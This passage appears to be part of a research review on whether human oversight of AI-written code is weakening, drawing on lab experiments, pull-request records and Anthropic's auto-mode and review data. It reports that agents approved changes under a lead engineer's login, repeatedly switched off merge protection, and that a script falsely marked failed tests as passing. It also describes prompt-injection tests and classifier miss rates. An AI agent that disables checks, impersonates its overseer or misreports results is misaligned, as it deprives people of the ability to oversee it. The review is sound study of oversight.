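Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before people reviewed AI-written code. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as machines take over routine work, operators get less of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. In a 2010 review of later experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and practice alone does not prevent it.

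In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés for a job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their numeracy, so he knew which ones were good at mathematics. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. They also judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with a weaker AI.

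His explanation is that effort is worthwhile only when the AI's advice is reasonably likely to be wrong. In his model, a recruiter can always find the right answer with effort, and makes that effort if an error is likely enough to justify it. No errors get through if the AI is useless, because the recruiter examines every case, or if it is perfect, because it makes none. Between these extremes, the recruiter trusts the AI in cases where it is usually right, and some errors get through. Bastani and Cachon's model of reviewers' pay relies on much the same reasoning.

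The evidence that recruiters put in less effort with the good AI is stronger than the evidence that they made worse decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the good AI and 75.4% with the weaker one. The gap was clearer on a measure that took confidence into account, but only just reached statistical significance. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases as well as in their stated accuracy, so it is unclear what recruiters were responding to. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

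Attention may also change quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. This fits the idea that people relax as soon as the agent succeeds, but the second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call it suggestive.

If reviewers' attention does fall as AI improves, it can cancel the improvement. Suppose the AI makes errors in 8% of items and reviewers catch 75% of them, so 2% of items have an escaped error. The AI's error rate then falls to 4%, but reviewers relax and catch only 25% of errors, so 3% of items have an escaped error. The firm's output is now worse even though the AI's error rate has halved, and this happened without any pressure from competitors.

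This can also make review look less valuable than it could be. The example firm loses $4,000 per escaped error, and its relaxed reviewers prevent $40 of losses per item, exactly what review costs. An executive who saw those figures might reasonably cancel review. But reviewers who still caught 75% of errors would prevent $120 of losses for the same $40. A careful audit after the cut would find an error rate of 4%, which could make competitive pressure look like the reason for the cut. The firm would actually have cut review because it had let its reviewers' attention lapse and then judged review by the result.

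### When people add nothing

So far we have assumed that a reviewer can only improve an item or leave it alone. Reviewers also change things that were right. If f is the share of correct items that a reviewer spoils, and both kinds of mistake do equal damage, review improves the result only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If an AI's error rate is 8% and reviewers catch half of the errors, they can spoil up to about 4% of correct items before they do more harm than good. That limit falls to about 0.5% when the error rate is 1%. A reviewer can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves, even if their skill and care stay the same.

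Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have been well past that point. By Collins's calculation, the good AI was right about 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time. They must have replaced at least 11 correct recommendations with wrong answers for every 100 résumés, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He makes the same argument about the weaker AI. It was right about 75% of the time, and the recruiters hardly changed that. A firm could stop reviewing that AI's recommendations without any improvement in the AI, because the reviewers added almost nothing.

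A larger body of evidence points the same way. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this as showing that teams did worse than either people or AI alone, but the combinations did beat people working without AI. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was better than the person and to do better when the person was better than the AI. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, we should therefore expect human checks to make results worse on more tasks.

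Those experiments are an imperfect guide to code review. Many of them asked people to make a decision with an AI's advice, so anyone who rejected good advice immediately got the answer wrong. A programmer who wrongly objects to a pull request usually starts a discussion, and the author can explain why the code is right. That takes time but rarely puts a new error into the product.

The need for review also depends on whether anyone can tell which items are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with rules for deciding which answers to pass to a clinician. Two systems had nearly the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. A hospital that switched from the first to the second could cut review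 by about a quarter and still meet the target, although its AI would make slightly more errors before review. The cut would be justified, but a researcher who compared only the systems' error rates would see no reason for it.

### Learning to find errors

A reviewer also has to know enough to recognise an error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is unsurprising. If programmers who work with AI learn less, their detection rate could fall over several years even if they try just as hard.

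Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library new to them. A random half had an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations). They had not finished their tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they offer the plausible explanation that people without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them on their own.

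How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations or about concepts averaged 65% or more. These groups had only two to seven members each. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

A coding agent leaves even less for the programmer to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Understanding was worse among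 those who pasted in their prompts or accepted the agent's edits automatically.

Neither experiment measured how many errors people catch in AI-written code, and both lasted hours at most. They show that people learn less about a task when AI does more of it, but not that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Still, they support an assumption behind the cost of rebuilding a review team, which is that newer staff at a firm that hands its coding to AI may later be unable to review that code well.

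### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers do badly partly because of the systems they review, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Overload and approval fatigue make this harder. Because the agent does the underlying work, the person also gets less practice at it and becomes less able to judge what the agent is doing.

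Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions and treat approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, and users will find errors harder to notice. They present this as a risk and do not measure it. Their paper is a review and an argument, and its evidence on loss of skill comes from several fields and includes self-reports.

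They consider the objection that people will need to watch AI systems less as the systems become better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what people want. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances that would make oversight unnecessary. They also doubt that perfect agents are possible, because an agent that serves many people will face conflicting needs. Training on human preferences can't be relied on to solve the problem if the people giving the feedback have stopped looking closely.

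This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish oversight altogether, but it is less convincing against a firm that only wants to review less. Such a firm can accept an imperfect agent if errors are rare enough that review costs more than it saves. But the firm has to know its error rate, and Mitchell and colleagues give good reasons to distrust an estimate based on how often its own staff approve the agent's work.

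Their argument also suggests a way for competition to weaken review that the simple model leaves out. They propose that agents make people stop and think, for example by asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, but acknowledge early evidence that users may like such systems less. If so, a developer that adds these pauses could lose customers to one that doesn't, and detection rates would fall at firms that had never decided to cut review. If the developer left the pauses out because nobody had thought about reviewers, competition would not be the cause.

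### From the laboratory to the office

In *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain that much of the empirical research on oversight uses controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Some features of these tasks probably make people look better at catching errors than they are at work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, whereas a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred changes gets much less encouragement to keep looking. Participants also wore glasses that recorded where they looked, and the researchers showed them their results after three tasks. One participant then suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second.

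Other features probably make people look worse. The participants worked alone on unfamiliar code that nobody would use, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Professional reviewers often know the codebase and may have to repair whatever they let through. It is uncertain whether this makes them more careful. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied professional pilots in a simulator in 1998 and found that telling them they were accountable made no measurable difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. A later experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that people relied less blindly on automation when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

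*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real scientific experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by a group of agents called "cogs". These figures aren't directly comparable with the 39% detection rate in the programming experiment, because other agents were also checking and may have caught errors before the person could. The figures also come from a record of corrections, which leaves out any error that nobody noticed. The paper suggests that people and agents were good at different things, with agents finding problems in code and logs while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

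Participants in these experiments faced no competing firm. The results can show that attention falls even without a rival, but not how much of the decline in real firms has causes other than competition. Firms could learn more by planting errors in their own review queues and recording the share that reviewers catch over several years, including before and after a competitor speeds up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, but warn that managers could use such monitoring to judge employees.

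## Independent records of how code is reviewed

Experiments on reviewers last a few hours, and the participants know they are being watched. To study how firms review code over several years, researchers use the records that programmers' tools keep of every pull request, including who opened it, who approved it and what the reviewers wrote.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. He et al. obtained the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

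The target applied to everyone from the same day, so nobody at the company could serve as a comparison. But developers began using AI in different months, which let He and colleagues compare them using staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one developer starts using AI in March and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while a colleague who has not started goes from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is four pull requests a month, the first developer's increase of six minus the colleague's increase of two. This assumes that whatever raised the colleague's output, such as the new target, would have raised the first developer's by the same amount.

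He et al. estimate that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level with continued use. Their evidence on the decline in review is weaker. They describe it as a single company-wide trend with no comparison group, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the decline.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Nearly all of the net decline in human review was therefore in reviews with written comments.

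People still reviewed more code in total, because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If coverage was still about 89% in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer. For each of those 100, there were 3.1 by April 2026, which makes 310, and about 211 of them had a human reviewer and 99 did not. The number of unreviewed pull requests therefore grew ninefold, while the number of reviewed ones rose from 89 to 211.

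The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, but also if twice as many changes arrived with half as many faults in each.

Delays are better evidence of overload. During 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took increasingly long, eventually at least 66 hours from first edit to merge. That figure fell in early 2026, but mainly because fewer changes got careful review. Among pull requests that got written comments from a person, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

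The evidence is weaker that the company reviewed less because it trusted AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target, the AI-written pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. A firm responding to better AI would probably have cut review of AI-written code first.

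The AI-written changes in this comparison may have been harder in ways that size does not capture. The comparison is also with human-written code from the same month, so AI-written code could have improved a great deal since 2024 and still need slightly more discussion than human-written code.

### Model releases, targets and rivals

The reliability explanation would be easier to test if better models had arrived on known dates while nothing else changed. Anthropic released three models during the period: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After each release, He and colleagues looked for a jump in developers' output. As a check, they also looked for one after a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found a jump as large as those after the real releases.

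AI use climbed steeply throughout, so almost any date would look like a turning point. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Its logs also don't show which model a developer was using. He et al. looked for a turning point in output, but a test on review would have the same problem, because review fell at the same time as the models improved and both AI use and the number of pull requests grew.

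The company's target put pressure on its staff because it measured success by merged pull requests, and careful review slows merging. But a company with no rivals could have set the same target. The executive may have been worried about competitors, or may have believed the large gains that AI's promoters were promising. Everyone at the company also worked in the same market, so comparing its employees can't show how much review it would have kept in a less competitive one.

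### What a flat revert rate can hide

If the company had cut review too far, we might expect it to revert more changes. He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not claim that quality held up in other ways.

But even a harmful cut in review might have had only a small effect on reverts. Suppose the error rate stayed the same and reviewers catch half of the errors in the changes they review. About 56% of all errors then escape at 89% coverage and 66% at 68% coverage, so the cut increases escaped errors by about a fifth. If only reviews with written comments catch anything, the increase is about a tenth. At a company where 2% of pull requests were reverts, that figure would rise to 2.4% at most, and automated reviewers could cancel the rise by catching a few more errors. We would therefore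 expect a roughly flat revert rate whether or not AI had improved.

Revert counts also leave out faults that programmers correct without undoing the whole change, and coding agents have made such corrections easy. As developers used more AI, He and colleagues estimate, their bug fixes grew to 2.6 times the earlier number, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times and reverts to 1.4 times. The extra fixes might have repaired faulty AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs.

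He and colleagues tried to find out by checking what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. The developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much. They seem to have been busier in general, not especially busy with repairs. This is only suggestive, because the data do not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

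The revert rate also cannot show whether the company undid unreviewed changes more often than reviewed ones, because He and colleagues counted the pull requests that were reverts without linking each one to the change it undid. Its denominator is a fast-growing number of pull requests, although some reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer. These limits are worth keeping in mind with any company's revert figures, including the ones Anthropic publishes about its own code.

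### Public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined public projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written changes by traces the tools leave, such as a standard line in the change description or the name of an agent's account.

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call fleet operators. Each account had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone and draw no conclusion about how much AI these accounts used, though accounts this busy generally rely on some kind of automation.

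The table leaves out the fleet operators. The second and fourth rows come from dividing Bodkin and colleagues' monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with a human reviewer | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

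Coverage barely fell outside the fleet accounts. If we combine the two June columns, it was about 77% at both dates. With the fleet accounts included, it fell from about 76% to 68%. Those accounts' share of merged changes grew from 5% to 15%, and the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. In projects that were active throughout, fleet coverage was still 44% in June 2026, so much of the drop happened in newer or previously quiet projects. A few dozen accounts explain almost all of the change in the overall figure, which on its own could suggest that reviewers everywhere had relaxed.

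In a typical month, AI-written changes were about 8 percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review. But the gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. This suggests that the gap comes from projects where a few people merge many changes, and that most teams do not treat AI-written code more leniently.

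### Does less comment on human-written code mean overload?

Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46% for other changes. The drop for other changes seems to count against the reliability explanation, because better AI would give reviewers a reason to review AI-written code less closely, but not human-written code. If they reviewed both less closely, the cause is probably something that affects all code, such as having too much of it to read.

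Part of the fall, however, comes from longer changes. In the group with no detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew by 65%, and comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues' line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers often have good reason to skip. A reviewer who objects to a change's design may also write just one comment, however long the change is.

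The group with no detected AI use probably contains a lot of AI-written code, too. Some popular tools leave no trace by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the traces that others leave. Regular contributors with no detected AI use typically submitted 2.3 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, which would be surprising if they all still wrote their code by hand.

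Hidden AI use could explain the whole fall to 46% of the old level if AI had written about 84% of the group's lines. This assumes that comments on truly human-written code stayed at their old level and that comments on hidden AI code fell to 36% of it, as they did for detected AI code. An 84% share would be high for public projects, but it isn't absurd, since Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If the hidden share were half, comments on truly human-written code would still have fallen to about 56% of the old level.

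Undetected AI use therefore weakens the argument for overload without removing it. AI may also have improved the code that people write, which would weaken the argument further. Programmers can ask an AI system to check their work before they submit it, and an automated reviewer may point out a fault before a colleague gets to it. Human reviewers would then comment less on human-written code because there were fewer faults left to point out. Overload still seems likely to explain some of the fall, because people in these projects were submitting far more code than before, but comment counts cannot show how much of the fall it explains.

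### Merges without feedback from anyone else

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a much larger difference between AI-assisted and human-written changes in public projects. No other person commented on or reviewed 79.0% of the merged pull requests that someone had written with an AI agent, compared with 19.8% of human-written pull requests in the same projects.

Their results for a third group suggest caution. When an agent had opened the pull request through its own account, people commented on or reviewed more than 98% of the merged changes. It would be odd if projects watched fully automated work so closely and ignored work that a person had helped to write, so most of this difference probably comes from how Gao and colleagues counted. They counted a developer's comments as human feedback if the agent posted under its own name, but not if the developer posted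 the agent's code under their own name, because the developer was then the author. Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem of definition when they tried to decide who had reviewed an agent's work.

Newcomers' AI-assisted changes got the least attention. By the paper's counts, about 87% of the changes in this group had no outside feedback (its abstract gives about 80%), and projects merged them in 0.18 days on average, compared with 3.68 days for newcomers' human-written changes. This suggests carelessness toward the people who know a project least, though some of these newcomers may not have been new. Gao and colleagues defined a newcomer as someone who had written none of the project's existing code just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request. That definition includes a developer who joined a week later and went on to write most of the project, as well as a long-time contributor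 using a second username.

Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used AI mostly for easy tasks, which would justify light review, but they did not test this. They compared two kinds of code change over the same period, so their results cannot show whether review of either kind was falling.

### Firms where reviewers ask for more changes

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of their paper, firms that adopted coding agents produced 23% more pull requests, and the share in which a reviewer requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%. We would expect that share to fall if AI-written code needed less review. Comments per pull request also rose by 35% and review time by 49%. The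 pull requests did not get noticeably longer, so length does not explain the extra comments.

The share of changes that reviewers send back could have nearly doubled because drafts became worse or because reviewers became stricter. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer whose company tightened review by requiring senior approval for AI-written code after such code had caused outages. Both may have happened at many firms.

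Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, wrote of an earlier version of the study that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineers' work, so it has some interest in good news about AI tools. But the two findings are compatible. If agents produce worse drafts and reviewers catch the additional errors, the finished code can be as good as before. In that case review has become more valuable, and a firm would be mistaken to cut it because its finished code looked fine.

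There is some evidence from public projects that AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong et al.'s analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, though they did find more comments on AI-written code.

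These results are evidence against the claim that AI-written code already needs less checking than a person's. They are weaker evidence about whether AI has improved. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after they adopted agents, which mostly compares human drafts with AI-assisted ones. The reliability explanation depends on whether the agents of 2026 are more reliable than those of a year or two earlier.

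The study also shows that review did not become lighter everywhere. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of workers who review code rose by 14% after adoption. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI reviewer by March 2026, but AI reviewers appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, compared with about 84% at He and colleagues' company. That company may be unusually far ahead in adopting AI review, or it may be atypical for other reasons.

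*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that successive AI tools have together raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. Most of the gain is lost after the code is written. Review could be part of the reason, along with testing, planning and deciding what is worth releasing.

### Approvals that agents filed

All of these studies treat an approval from a person's account as a human review. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, shows how this assumption can be wrong by auditing his own team's records. He is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses financial documents for lenders.

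From 3 October 2026, the team's main codebase accepted a change only if an account other than the author's had approved it and an automated test had passed. By 16 October, the team had merged 263 changes under this rule, not counting routine updates by bots, and all had the required approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent logged in as Manji, the technical lead. In at least 57 of those cases, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub, the site that hosts the code, recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by Manji.

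In some of those 71 cases, Manji had made the decision himself and an agent passed it on. In others, he left the decision to an agent he had told to look for problems. He kept no record of which was which. The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers. One of the engineers told Manji that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides. This is a real human check, but it can miss problems that the agents missed.

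The rule also depended on agents not interfering with it. In the weeks before 3 October, agents working through Manji's account repeatedly switched the protection off to merge a change, then switched it back on. Once, a script recorded four merges as passing their tests when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested in time.

Recorded approvals can rise sharply without a matching increase in human review. Before 28 September, 32% of merged changes had an approval from a second account, and from 3 October all of them did. The team tightened its rule to prepare for a security audit, after prospective clients asked how it protected their confidential documents. This resembles the case in the formal model where customers reward review and competition increases it. But these clients could see only the record of an approval, so the firm had a reason to produce that record whether or not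 anyone read the code.

We can't infer how common this is from one very small team that relies heavily on agents, but the usual safeguards would miss it. He and colleagues removed automated reviewers by looking for bot-like names and repetitive text, and Bodkin and colleagues relied on account types and names. An agent that uses a person's login and writes varied comments would pass both filters. If the practice has spread, human coverage has fallen further than these studies report, and some of the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company may have involved no reading.

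### What the records would need

The most important missing number is the error rate of AI-written code before review. A firm could estimate it by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of unreviewed changes each quarter, with plenty of time for each one. The firm could add known errors to the sample to estimate how many faults the engineers miss. It would also need to record which model wrote each change and how hard the task was, because better models tend to get harder work. If the error rate fell on tasks of similar difficulty before the firm cut review, that would support the reliability explanation.

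Error counts alone would not be enough, because a misspelled label and a leaked password each count as one error. The records would have to link each failure to the change that caused it, estimate the loss, and show whether a person had reviewed the change. A firm could then see whether it had dropped review where little was at stake or where delay was most expensive.

Even perfect records from one company wouldn't settle what role competition plays, because all of its teams face the same rivals. Researchers need to compare firms that use similar AI tools but differ in how easily their customers can switch to a rival. Chen and Stratton's data might be a good place to start, because it already covers review at hundreds of firms. Adding the number of close competitors each firm has would let researchers check whether firms with more competitors cut review further at the same error rate. A sudden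 change in competition, such as a rival's launch or collapse, would give a stronger test, because the firm's incentive to ship quickly would change while its AI tools stayed the same.

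## What AI developers report about their own review

Pull-request records start when a code change is ready for review. Companies that make coding agents can also see what happens earlier, because their products log the commands an agent runs and whether the user approved them. Anthropic seems to have published the most detailed figures of this kind, on both its customers and its own engineers.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

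Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's instruction and stopping.

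Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the agent may do something irreversible before the user steps in. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The comparison mixes the effect of experience with differences in users and models. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and newer models were available by the time of their later sessions.

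The longest turns also got longer. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026, one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that autonomy would have jumped at each release if it depended only on what the models could do. Steadily growing trust does fit this pattern better than sudden jumps in capability. But the increase could also be smooth if users took weeks to discover what a better model can do, or if a few more users each week grew tired of supervising.

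A smooth curve also can't show whether the trust is warranted. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one session out of 500. A user has an 82% chance of getting through the first 100 sessions without one, and may reasonably feel that the agent has earned more freedom. Whether it has depends on how much harm the mistake would do, which the user can't learn from sessions without one.

Anthropic's figures on its own staff are more informative because they include whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If employees had just stopped paying attention, we would not expect more of their hard tasks to succeed. However, Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, so it may have overlooked the same faults as the employees. The intervention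 figure also covers all sessions, not only those with the hardest tasks.

The study also has some evidence of overload. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If people cut supervision where errors were rarest, they would probably be less involved in the simplest tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

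### From permission prompts to an automated check

In its March 2026 account of auto mode, the automated alternative to permission prompts, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of the prompts. That figure later rose to 97%. Yet according to Anthropic's August announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval. They clearly still read some of what they are asked to approve, though a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command.

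Many users had already turned off most permission prompts. About 62% had at some point turned off either all prompts or those for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. For users who had turned prompts off, an automated check replaced very little human review.

Auto mode sends potentially harmful actions to a classifier, an AI system that allows or blocks each one. A fast filter errs toward blocking, and a slower step reconsiders the actions it flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

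To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Keeping the testers as an additional check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

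The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve a long stream of mostly harmless commands, but people might do much better if they saw only the few that a classifier flagged as suspicious.

Auto mode's own error rate varies with the test:

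| What Anthropic tested | Auto mode's errors |
|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | Missed 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Missed 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Missed 7% |
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |

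The 52 real actions are the closest to everyday use, but the 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because auto mode does not check some of the agent's edits to files.

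Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and the unflagged sessions contained no such actions, the rate would be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

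A test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, helps to separate the effect of a better model from that of a better check. The company hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each one ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no attacks left for auto mode's classifier to stop. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19% of attacks succeeded without a check and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. For this one kind of risk, Claude users could drop approvals because the model was reliable, while Codex users depended on the check. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

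### How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

Anthropic has also reduced human review of finished code changes. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code itself, and the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) says the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so a change could merge without human review in the usual sense, by someone other than its author.

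Every change goes through automated tests and separate bug and security reviews by AI agents, and any unresolved finding blocks it. A classifier then decides how many people must approve it. The Japanese technology site @IT lists the tiers in its summary of the team's account:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
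| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

Another classifier can call in a person even when the tier does not require one.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu says that people once reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review of particular files once the automated reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues there". Human owners still review every change to the product's core code.

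The safest changes lost human review first, as we would expect if better reliability explained the decline. But a firm under competitive pressure might well start with the same changes, unless delays to other changes hurt it much more. The 100% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it can include only issues that somebody eventually noticed. It leaves out any error that both a person and the automated reviewer missed and that has not yet caused trouble.

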